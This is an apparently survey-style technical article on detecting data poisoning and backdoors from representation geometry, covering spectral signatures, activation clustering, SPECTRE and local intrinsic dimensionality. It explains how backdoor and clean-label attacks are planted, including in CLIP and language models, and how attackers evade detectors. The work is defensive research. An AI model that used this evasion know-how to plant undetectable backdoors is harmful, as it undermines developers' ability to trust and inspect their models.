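# Detecting poisoned training data from the local geometry of learned representations

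## What data poisoning is and what a signature in representations would be

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. An attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples, the developer trains on them without noticing, and the resulting model misbehaves in a way the attacker intended. These examples are called poisoned samples, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate. A developer who could find the poisoned samples could delete them and retrain, so a good deal of defensive research has gone into finding them.

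Some of that research studies the model's internal representations. A neural network turns each training example into long lists of numbers as it computes its output, and each list can be treated as a point in space. Researchers hope that the points for poisoned examples are displaced from the rest or lie in unusually sparse or crowded neighbourhoods. It is much easier to show that poisoned examples are unusual on average than to pick them out of millions of ordinary ones.

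### Kinds of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Researchers showed early on that an attacker can do this to a spam filter by sending it spam full of words from ordinary email. After retraining, the filter starts to reject legitimate mail. Developers usually notice such attacks because they see the accuracy fall. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on only one or a few chosen inputs.

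A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or a particular phrase in a text. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), gives the standard example of a classifier that recognises stop signs but classifies one as a speed limit sign when it has a small yellow sticker on it. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests because their inputs do not contain the trigger. Most work on detecting poisoning through representations concerns backdoors.

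Attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that change only the label, only the input, or both. Most backdoors change both. For example, the attacker pastes the trigger on pictures of all sorts and labels them all "cat". Because the label contradicts the picture, the model can fit these examples only by learning that the trigger means cat, which it learns readily. However, anyone who looks through the data may notice an aeroplane labelled "cat".

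A clean-label attack avoids this by putting the trigger only on images that really show cats. The label is then correct, but the model can predict it from the cat itself, so training pushes it much less toward relying on the trigger. Attackers compensate by distorting the cat slightly so that it is harder to learn from, as Goldblum and colleagues describe, and by poisoning more samples. Clean-label attacks also suit settings where the attacker doesn't control the labels. For instance, an attacker can submit malicious files to a malware database, but antivirus software labels them.

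Targeted attacks are mostly clean-label too, and some of them work directly on the geometry of representations. In a feature collision attack, the attacker starts from an image *b* of one class and searches for a new image *x* that minimises

‖f(*x*) − f(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²,

where f(*x*) is the vector the network computes for *x*, and *t* is the image the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The term with f pulls *x* towards *t* inside the network. The term with β keeps *x* looking like *b* to a person. If enough such images crowd around *t*, training assigns the whole region to the class of *b*, and *t* goes with it. This attack leaves a trace by construction: the poisoned sample lies among neighbours whose labels differ from its own, and at least one defence uses exactly that.

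Outsiders can get samples like these into real training sets. Many web-scale image datasets are only lists of links, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose which images later downloaders receive from it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million captioned images each, for 60 US dollars. They found no sign that anyone had done so.

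Poisoning a very small share of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that an attacker usually has to poison 1% to 10% of the data to backdoor an ordinary image classifier. But they produced a working backdoor in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, by adding a patch trigger to 0.01% of the images. Anthropic and its partners needed only 250 documents to backdoor language models.

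### The standard experiment

Nearly all the evidence about detection comes from one experimental design, in which researchers poison the data themselves and then try to detect the poison. In a recent and typical example, *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a clean dataset such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They poison a known share of it, usually 1% or 5%, and train a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on the result.

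Researchers first check that the attack worked, using two measurements. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images the model gets right, should stay close to normal. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test images on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, should be high. The detector then receives the poisoned dataset and the trained model, but not the list of planted samples, and flags suspected poison. Some detectors also receive a clean reference set, here 30 images per class that the defender knows to be safe. The researchers planted the poison, so they can count how many flags are correct. Yang and colleagues run each setting ten times. They also delete the flagged images and retrain the model to see whether the backdoor disappears.

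Yang and colleagues deliberately take the representations from a model that has already learned the backdoor, because a network that ignored the trigger might compute nearly the same numbers with and without it. They therefore keep only attacks with a success rate above 80%. On two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this rule excluded three clean-label attacks. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since a backdoor that does not work needs no detector. But the cutoff also leaves out backdoors that work 40% of the time, which would still worry a developer, so the experiments provide no evidence about detecting them.

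The poisoning rate also affects how well detection works. According to NIST, methods that clean the training data do better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, and an attacker can give up some success to be harder to detect. In CIFAR-10, a detector has 2,500 poisoned images in which to find a pattern at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only five at 0.01%.

### Representations, neighbourhoods and k-distance

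Looking for outliers is an older idea than looking at representations. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) looked for them in the input features of simple linear classifiers. They studied attacks in which the poisoned points were chosen to do the most damage, with no limit on how strange they could look. These points landed far from the genuine data, so an outlier filter could remove them. Attacks that only flipped labels did less damage to an undefended classifier, but they were much harder to detect and so did more damage once the filter was in place. A detector's success against unconstrained attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would catch an attacker who makes poisoned points look normal.

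Distances between raw inputs are of little use for images and text, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. A trained network's internal representations emphasize whatever helps it choose the right label, so they should also emphasize a trigger if the trigger helps. Goldblum and colleagues give this as the reason detection moved from raw inputs to internal representations.

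A representation is the vector of activations that a network computes for an input at a given layer. If the vector has *d* numbers, each training example is a point in *d*-dimensional space. The distance between two points is usually Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The alternative is cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two vectors. Euclidean distances have no natural unit here. If every activation in a network doubled, every Euclidean distance would double too, so a Euclidean distance is meaningful only in comparison with others from the same model.

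The local neighbourhood of a sample is the *k* samples whose representations are nearest to its own, and the k-distance is the distance to the farthest of them. A large k-distance means a sparse neighbourhood. Suppose the representations have only two dimensions, with four clean samples at the corners of a unit square and three poisoned samples close together some distance away.

| Sample | Position | k-distance, k = 2 | k-distance, k = 3 |
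|---|---|---|---|
| Each clean sample | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Poisoned | (4,5) | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Poisoned | (4,6) | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Poisoned | (5,5) | 1.4 | 5.7 |

With k = 3 the poisoned samples stand out. With k = 2 they look almost ordinary, because the two nearest neighbors of each are also poisoned and close by. If there were only one poisoned sample, at (4,5), even k = 1 would expose it, with a distance of 5.0. Whether a given k exposes poisoned samples therefore depends on how many there are. Huang and colleagues saw this effect in CLIP. As they raised the poisoning rate within a batch of images, the k-distances of backdoored images fell sharply while those of clean images hardly changed.

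### Three forms of the hypothesis

The simplest geometric trace that poisoning could leave is a common shift. If every poisoned sample carries the same trigger, the trigger may add roughly the same vector *u* to each sample's representation *h*, so that *h* = *c* + *u*, where *c* is the representation the image would have had without the trigger. A detector then estimates the direction of *u* and measures how far each sample lies along it. Yang and colleagues build on this idea by first subtracting from each sample the closest match they can blend from clean images with the same label. This accounts for ordinary differences within a class, such as those between a black cat and a ginger cat. They model the remainder in each class as a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions, one centred on zero and one on *u*, and score each sample by its projection onto *u*.

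A signature may also appear in the neighbourhoods of poisoned samples. Their k-distances may be unusually large or small, or their number of neighbours may grow at an unusual rate as the radius increases. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures that growth. If doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by four, the dimension is 2, as on a flat sheet; if it multiplies them by eight, the dimension is 3, as in a solid volume. Dimension is separate from density, since stretching a flat sheet of points makes every neighbourhood sparser without changing its dimension.

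The remaining version of the signature concerns the shape of the whole point cloud. Persistent homology links any two points closer than some threshold, then raises the threshold. As it rises, separate clusters merge, and the links form loops that later fill in. The method records the thresholds at which each cluster or loop appears and vanishes. Poisoning might add a cluster, or create loops that persist over a wider range of thresholds than those in clean data.

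One of these claims can hold for a dataset while the others fail. If a trigger moves every poisoned sample a small distance in the same direction, the poisoned samples can stay mixed in with the clean ones. The shift is easy to measure when averaged over enough samples, but no single neighbourhood looks odd. If the trigger instead pushes each sample outward in a different direction, the neighbourhoods become sparse, but the pushes cancel and there is no common shift. The poisoned samples could also form a broad band around a clean cluster, with the same spacing as the clean samples. The average position is then unchanged and most neighbourhoods look normal, but the cloud contains a large loop. A positive or negative result on one test therefore does not settle the others. All of the claims assume some form of latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples lie apart in representation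 space, and some attacks deliberately weaken this separation.

### Signatures of groups and signatures of samples

A group-level signature is a statistic that differs between a set of poisoned samples and a set of clean ones. A sample-level signature is a score that identifies individual poisoned samples in a dataset that also contains clean ones. There can be strong evidence for a group-level signature but almost none for a sample-level one.

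A geometric score can differ reliably between clean and poisoned samples and still be too weak to filter out the poison. For example, a score might be normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 3, averaging 10 for clean samples and 11 for poisoned ones. With 500 samples of each kind, the averages would differ by more than five standard errors, far more than chance would produce. But a cutoff that keeps 99% of clean samples would be about 17, and only about 2% of poisoned samples would score above it, so the filter would leave almost all of the backdoor's training data in place.

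Some statistics describe a group of samples and give no score to any single one. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after changing some of the labels at random, which is label corruption without an attacker. Late in training, they compared 300 images with changed labels to 300 with intact labels. The total lifetime of the loops was higher for the images with changed labels, by a factor of 1.29 at the lower noise setting and 1.37 at the higher. It was higher in all eight training runs at each setting.

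However, they had to know which labels were wrong to form the two clouds, and that is what a defender wants to find out. The loops don't identify the mislabeled samples either. In a smaller artificial task, Sun and colleagues traced the longest-lived loop and found no sign that samples with flipped labels were over-represented along it.

If each supplier's data arrive in a separate lot, group-level signatures can show which supplier to distrust. They can also narrow the search for poisoned examples. Yang and colleagues first compare the estimated shift in each class with the typical shift across classes, then score individual images only in classes whose shift is far from typical. Deleting the poison still depends on scoring individual images, because a developer who knows only that the "cat" class contains poisoned images must either delete the whole class or keep all of it.

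### Error rates and the size of the haystack

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags. Lowering the score cutoff for flagging a sample raises both. To compare detectors without fixing a cutoff, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The score in the example above, which separated the groups by five standard errors, has an AUC of about 0.59.

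A detector's practical value depends on how rare the poison is, although none of these numbers does. In a dataset of 3 million samples with 300 poisoned (0.01%), a detector with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 1% flags all 300 poisoned samples and about 30,000 clean ones, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, the same detector flags 2,500 poisoned images and 475 clean ones, so 84% of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct in the larger dataset, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

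How much these false positives matter depends on what the flags are for. A developer who only wants a safe training set can delete all 30,300 flagged samples and lose 1% of the data, which is acceptable unless the clean samples among them are concentrated in a rare and valuable part of the dataset. But a list that is 99% clean is close to useless for someone who wants to inspect the flagged samples by hand or trace them back to an attacker.

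A false positive rate of 1% would also be good by current standards. In *RPP (2026)*, nine detectors tested on the plain patch trigger had false positive rates between 2.8% and 22.7%. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.5% of CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned web images, and set the cutoff low enough to catch every poisoned pair. Their detector's average AUC was 0.9867, but at that cutoff it flagged an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs. In 3 million pairs, that would be roughly 173,000 clean pairs flagged, along with 15,000 poisoned ones.

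A detector can raise false alarms even when none of the training data is poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection (2026)* includes a test on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, using a detector that looks for clusters in the representations. The detector flagged no images in three of five training runs, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seed, and the false alarms remain unexplained.

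## Spectral signatures: one direction that separates poisoned images

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a test for a shift that poisoned images share in their representations. Researchers still use the test as a standard baseline. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger on pictures of aeroplanes and labels them "bird". The bird class then contains a large group of real birds and a small group of mislabelled aeroplanes. If the two groups have different average representations, the class's representations spread further than usual along the line between the averages. The test finds the direction in which they spread furthest and treats images far out along it as suspect. Later work, such as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), applies the test to models of program code.

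The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, compute the representation R(*xᵢ*) of every image at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the class's mean representation R̂ from each one and stack the results as the rows of a matrix *M*.
4. Find the top right singular vector *v* of *M*. This is the direction, written as a vector of length 1, in which the centred representations have the largest variance.
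5. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(*xᵢ*) − R̂) · *v*)², its squared distance from the class mean along *v*.
6. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender thinks likely, and retrain from scratch.

The vector *v* is also the top eigenvector of the class's covariance matrix. A matrix's eigenvalues are called its spectrum, hence the name "spectral signature".

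The defender has to guess how many images are poisoned, and the test removes a number of images set by that guess, even if none are poisoned. If the defender guesses 250 on CIFAR-10, the test removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is a false positive rate of 7%. These removals barely reduced accuracy in the experiments, but a developer cannot use the test to find out whether a dataset contains poison.

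### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues put a trigger, either a single pixel or a small X or L shape, on images from one class and added these to the training set under the label of another. They usually needed 250 such images, 5% of the target class and about 0.5% of the training set, for an attack success rate of around 90%. Across the eight attacks in their main results, the success rate with 250 images ranged from 74% to 99.8%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% to 93%, the same as without poisoning.

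One round of removal eliminated all 250 poisoned images in four of the eight attacks and left 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the attack success rate in that case was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned data. In all eight attacks, the rate after retraining was within one percentage point of the clean network's. A filter can therefore miss some poisoned images and still remove the backdoor, as long as too few remain for the network to learn the trigger.

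The stretching is visible in the singular values. When Tran and colleagues added aeroplanes labelled as birds, the largest singular value of the bird class rose from 1,194 to 1,613. When they added cars labelled as cats, that of the cat class rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second-largest values rose much less, from 1,116 to 1,207 for birds and from 892 to 1,031 for cats, which fits the idea that the poison adds variance mainly in one direction. These increases are a group-level signature, and a defender could not observe them without a clean copy of the class for comparison. The sample-level evidence is how many poisoned images the scores caught.

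The same test failed on raw pixels, even without data augmentation, which moves the trigger around by randomly flipping and shifting the training images. Simpler statistics on the representations, such as the length of each vector, left a large overlap between poisoned and clean images.

Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer at which the test removed the most poisoned images on average. A defender who does not know which images are poisoned cannot choose a layer this way, although they found that many of the later layers worked. They also merged cats and dogs into a single class of "pets" to check whether a varied class would hide the poison. With cars labelled as pets, the test still removed every poisoned image in all the runs they tabulated.

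### Why training would amplify a trigger

Tran and colleagues give an intuitive explanation, without a proof, for why poisoned images are easier to separate by their representations than by their pixels. Altering one pixel barely changes the image's pixel values overall. But the network can fit the false label only by using the trigger, so deeper in the network that pixel has to outweigh everything that makes the picture look like an aeroplane. Training therefore strengthens the trigger's signal until it moves the representation a long way.

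But the trigger moves the image towards the class in which the detector will search for it. Granziol (2026) measured this in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, using CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and the representations just before the network's final layer. The averages of the nine other classes lay between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the average of the target class. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8 units. A trigger can therefore move an aeroplane far from the other aeroplanes and close to the real birds. Detection may work better at an earlier layer, where the trigger already affects the representation but the poisoned images have not yet merged with the real birds.

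### When the top direction is guaranteed to work

Tran and colleagues also gave a condition under which the test must succeed. Let *D* be the distribution of clean representations in a class, *W* that of the poisoned ones, and ε the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. The whole class then has the distribution *F* = (1 − ε)*D* + ε*W*, with mean μ_F and top eigenvector *v*. They call *D* and *W* ε-spectrally separable if some threshold *t* satisfies both

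Pr over *D* of |(*X* − μ_F) · *v*| > *t* is less than ε,

Pr over *W* of |(*X* − μ_F) · *v*| < *t* is less than ε.

In other words, the fraction of clean images beyond the threshold and the fraction of poisoned images within it are both less than ε. This standard is loose enough that, with 250 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, the threshold could catch nearly all the poisoned images and almost as many clean ones.

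Their lemma says that *D* and *W* are separable if neither has a variance above σ² in any direction and the squared distance between their means is large enough:

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The first part of the proof uses the covariance of the whole class, which is (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is the difference between the two groups' means and Σ_D and Σ_W are their covariances. The last term adds variance only along Δ, so if it is large enough compared with σ², the direction of greatest variance, *v*, must lie close to Δ. The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/*s*² of any distribution lies more than *s* standard deviations from its mean. When ε is 5%, this means allowing about 4.5 standard deviations for each group. The rest of the required distance allows for an imperfect match between *v* and Δ.

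When 5% of a class is poisoned, a distance of about 11 standard deviations is enough. At 1% of the class, about 24 is enough, and at 0.01%, about 245. If an attacker poisons 0.01% of the whole CIFAR-10 dataset and gives all five images the same label, they make up 0.1% of that class, and a distance of 77 standard deviations is enough. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, poisoning the same share of the dataset would make 9% of the target class poisoned, and about 8 standard deviations would be enough.

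The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so poison may still be detectable when the condition fails, but detection is no longer guaranteed. The condition is strict because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every possible distribution, including ones with very heavy tails. If both groups were bell-shaped and the defender already knew the right direction, a separation of about four standard deviations would be enough at 5%. The bird attack probably fell short of the lemma's condition too. Adding the aeroplanes moved the class average by 6.2 units. If there were 500 of them, the two groups were 68 units apart, which is about four standard deviations of the clean birds in their widest direction, and the lemma requires eight.

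The guarantee also does not strictly cover real datasets of this size. Its finite-sample version needs on the order of (*d*/ε) log *n* images, where *d* is the dimension of the representations and *n* the number of images. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, *d*/ε alone is about 82,000, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so the case for the test rests on the experiments.

### Activation clustering

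*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), published in the same month, describes a test that does not require the defender to guess how much of the data is poisoned. The test takes the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to ten dimensions and splits each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. The defender then removes a whole cluster instead of a fixed quota of outliers.

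K-means splits even a clean class into two clusters, so Chen and colleagues needed a way to tell whether either cluster was poisoned. The simplest is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and the most uneven split was 70/30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. Another way is to use the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes at least 0.13, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09. The most reliable way was to retrain the model without a suspect cluster and then use it to classify the removed images. It mostly assigned clean images the label they already had, and poisoned images the label of the class they had come from.

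With 10% of each class poisoned in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the clusters separated poisoned images from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave 58.6%. The method made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text. But these poisoning rates were high. In the traffic-sign data, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so they tested detection only at 15% and above.

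Detection can also fail when poisoning is very heavy. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* reran both tests on CIFAR-10 with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set poisoned. All the poison went into one class, making up 9%, 33% and 50% of it. As the poisoning rate rose, the spectral test's AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545, close to chance. Clustering caught 92% and 96% of the poison at the two lower rates but none at the highest, where the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

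Clustering probably failed because this version, to avoid false alarms, ignores any cluster holding more than 35% of its class. The paper does not explain the spectral failure, but the formula for the score predicts it. When the two groups are equally large, the class mean lies halfway between them, so the poisoned and clean images are equally far from it. Part of the earlier decline is also an artefact of how the paper pools the classes. It first converts each score to a rank within its class, so the top images of every clean class rank as high as the top images of the target class. Even a perfect ranking within the target class could have reached only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 at the three rates.

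### SPECTRE and the problem of the wrong direction

Small doses of poison are the more serious weakness, because attackers have strong reason to use them. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger on trucks labelled as deer. They helped the clustering method by telling it which of its two clusters held the larger share of poison. Their own method, also called SPECTRE, did far better than either.

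| Poisoned images added | Attack success rate without a defence | Removed by the spectral test | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 |

At 125 images, the spectral test used its whole quota on clean images, and the attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining.

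Hayase and colleagues traced the failure to the direction *v*. Clean images in a class vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose their variance is 100 in the widest direction and 1 in the direction of the trigger, and 125 poisoned images lie 10 units away from the 5,000 clean ones in the trigger's direction. The poison is then ten standard deviations out and easy to see in that direction. But it makes up only 2.4% of the class, so it raises the variance there only from 1 to about 3.4. The top singular vector still points along the direction with a variance of 100, where the poison looks ordinary. K-means has the same problem. Cutting a bell-shaped clean class in half along its widest direction reduces the squared distances to the centres by about 64 per image on average, while isolating the poison reduces them by only about 2.4.

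SPECTRE addresses this problem by whitening the data, which rescales the representations so that the clean images have the same variance in every direction. In the example, the variance would then be 3.4 in the trigger's direction and about 1 in every other direction, so the top singular vector would point in the trigger's direction.

However, the defender does not know which images are clean, and the ordinary covariance of the whole class includes the poisoned ones. Whitening with it would shrink the variance along the trigger's direction to 1, the same as in every other direction, and erase the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a construction in which this happens. The top direction becomes effectively random, and filtering does not lower the poisoned share.

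SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance. The estimator assumes that the clean data are roughly bell-shaped, repeatedly checks for more spread than such data would show, and discards the points that cause it. It needs far more samples than dimensions, so Hayase and colleagues first project the representations onto at most about 100 leading directions, choosing the number automatically.

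They also changed the score. For a whitened representation *h*, it is

τ = *h*ᵀ*Qh* / Tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp(α(Σ − *I*)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)),

where Σ is the covariance of the whitened data, ‖Σ‖ its largest eigenvalue, *I* the identity matrix and Tr the sum of the diagonal entries. When α is 0, the score counts every direction equally and reduces to the squared length of *h*. As α grows, it depends more and more on the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, so that several directions can contribute when the poison is spread over them.

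An attacker can deliberately spread the signal that separates poisoned images across several directions. In a three-way pixel attack, the attacker divides the poisoned images into three groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and uses all three pixels together on test images. Of 500 poisoned images, the spectral test removed 147 and SPECTRE removed 486.

The robust estimate accounts for much of the improvement. Of 125 single-pixel poisoned images, SPECTRE removed none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening, and more than 120 with robust whitening. In clean-label attacks, it also removed every poisoned image whenever the attack success rate was above 10%.

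SPECTRE still requires a guess at the number of poisoned images, and it does not always work. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes. With 125 dogs labelled as cats and a three-way trigger, SPECTRE removed one poisoned image, and the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after retraining. With 500 aeroplanes labelled as trucks, it removed 374 and left a backdoor that worked 58% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined, which would leave no separation for whitening to enlarge. Granziol's measurements near the output show that such merging does occur.

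### Poison in the spectrum of the input Hessian

*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) analyses mathematically when poison becomes visible in the spectrum of the input Hessian, rather than the spectrum of the representations. The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to the pixel values. Its top eigenvector is the pattern of pixel changes along which the loss curves most sharply. This eigenvector describes the trained model, not the positions of training samples. It may show a defender what the trigger looks like, but it gives no score for picking out poisoned samples.

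In linear regression, where the model predicts β · *x*, the Hessian of the squared error is proportional to ββᵀ, so its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along the weight vector β. Granziol and Flynn took random data with two labels, added a fixed trigger vector to some of the samples and flipped those samples' labels. They used random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of very large random matrices, to calculate the weights the model would learn. The component of β along the trigger grows with the share of poisoned samples and shrinks as regularisation, the penalty on large weights, increases.

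The same pattern appeared in a simple classifier of handwritten digits. When 10% of the images outside the target class carried a small cross, the cross was clearly visible in the top eigenvector. In a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the top eigenvector matched the trigger less closely as Granziol and Flynn reduced the amount of poison, and the match disappeared well before the attack stopped working. They found the same on ImageNet. Their theory does not cover deep networks, and they considered only triggers that add the same pattern to every image.

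Granziol's later paper offers an explanation for this lag. It replaces the linear model with kernel regression, in which each training sample influences predictions nearby and the influence fades over a length ℓ. If the poisoned samples form a tight cluster at distance *r* from a triggered test input and dominate the prediction there, the curvature they cause is

(*r*²/ℓ⁴) × (change in the prediction)².

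Moving the cluster from a distance of ℓ to ℓ/10 cuts the curvature a hundredfold for the same change in the prediction. An attack can therefore succeed fully while barely changing the input Hessian. In a linear model, the corresponding factor does not shrink this way.

Granziol calls such poison provably invisible to spectral detection, but the proof concerns curvature with respect to the input and does not show that the poison is invisible among the representations. The calculation assumes that the poisoned samples are nearly identical, and in the CIFAR-10 measurements the triggered images of every class were more tightly packed than the clean ones. The density of their neighbourhoods could reveal samples packed that closely, even if no single direction separates them from the rest of the class.

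## Local intrinsic dimensionality as a test for poisoned samples

The spectral tests work best when the poisoned samples in a class share a direction. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) scores each sample by the distances to its neighbours, so it might also detect poisoned samples that have moved in different directions.

### From neighbour counts to a score

To measure exactly how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, let F(*r*) be the share of the data within distance *r* of a sample, and F′(*r*) the rate at which that share rises. At radius *r*,

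LID(*r*) = *r* F′(*r*) / F(*r*),

and the LID of the sample is the value this ratio approaches as *r* shrinks to zero. Roughly, it is the percentage by which the neighbour count rises when the radius rises by 1%. If the data fill *m* dimensions evenly, F(*r*) is proportional to *r*ᵐ and the LID is *m*.

Real datasets provide only a limited number of neighbours, so researchers estimate LID from the *k* nearest. The usual estimator, which comes from maximum likelihood, is

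LID ≈ −[(1/*k*) Σ ln(*rᵢ*/*r*ₖ)]⁻¹,

where *rᵢ* is the distance to the *i*-th neighbour, *r*ₖ is the k-distance and the sum runs over all *k* neighbours.

Suppose a sample has four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms are −0.693, −0.357, −0.105 and 0, which average −0.289, so the estimate is about 3.5. If the distances are 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, the average is −0.044 and the estimate is about 22.6. The k-distance is 1.0 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two samples.

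*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed using LID to recognise adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a trained model. To show how LID differs from density, the paper compares a normal point and an adversarial point that each have 50 neighbours at the same average distance. The estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

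### Why a displaced sample scores high

Suppose the clean data lie along a straight line, and a sample on the line has neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Its estimated LID is 1.7. If an attacker moves the sample one unit away from the line, at right angles, the distances become 1.03, 1.12, 1.25 and 1.41, and the estimate rises to 5.9. At three units, the distances all lie between 3.01 and 3.16, and the estimate is 36. The estimate is this high because the sample is now almost equally far from all its neighbours, not because the data have 36 dimensions.

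Ma and colleagues also argue that clean images occupy a low-dimensional part of the high-dimensional space of possible images. An attacker can change every pixel, so an altered image will probably leave that part. Its neighbours then tend to come from several separate groups of clean data, which together span more dimensions than any one group.

Their detector, a classifier trained on LID estimates from a network's layers, generally beat earlier ones across five attacks and three image datasets. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied the attacks' settings in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* and found that the detector did less well. On CIFAR-10, it caught 89% of the adversarial examples from one standard attack at the attack's lowest confidence setting. It caught 43% at a higher setting, which makes the model more confident in its wrong answer, even though they had trained the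 detector on examples made with that setting.

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a mathematical link between the size of a displacement and LID. They consider a clean point *a*, its new position *b* after the attack, and a clean reference point *c*. Let *s* be the distance from *b* to *a*, let *y* be the larger distance from *b* to *c*, and let F now count the data around *b*. For a large enough dataset and a small positive number η, they prove that

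ln(F(*y*)/F(*s*)) / ln(*y*/*s* + η) ≤ LID(*b*) ≤ ln(F(*y*)/F(*s*)) / ln(*y*/*s* − η).

As *b* moves far from both clean points, *y*/*s* approaches 1 and the denominators shrink, which raises both bounds if the numerator stays the same. But the numerator can shrink too. If the data around *b* fill *m* dimensions evenly, the two effects cancel and the bounds stay close to *m* wherever *b* is. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a larger displacement raises LID; whether it does depends on how the data lie around *b*.

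Weerasinghe and colleagues also tested the link on 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using raw pixels. They shifted each image in the direction that most increased a model's training error, and both the bounds and the estimated LID rose with the size of the shift. Only 5.56% of the shifts on MNIST and 0.65% on CIFAR-10 brought the image closer to its reference point. But the shifts were as large as 2.5 times the distance between the image and that point, and the bounds became unstable for shifts close to zero. A trigger of a few pixels is a small shift in pixel space, so the result applies to backdoors only if a trained network enlarges that shift.

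### Poisoned regression data

Some of the first tests of LID on training data involved regression, in which a model predicts a number such as the price of a house. In *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020) studied linear regression on five datasets. They computed LID from raw features, such as floor area and year of construction, rather than learned representations. Their attacker could poison up to 20% of the training set, moving points in whatever direction most increased the model's error.

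Their score, N-LID, compares a sample with its neighbourhood:

N-LID(*x*) = (average LID of the *k* nearest neighbours of *x*) / LID(*x*).

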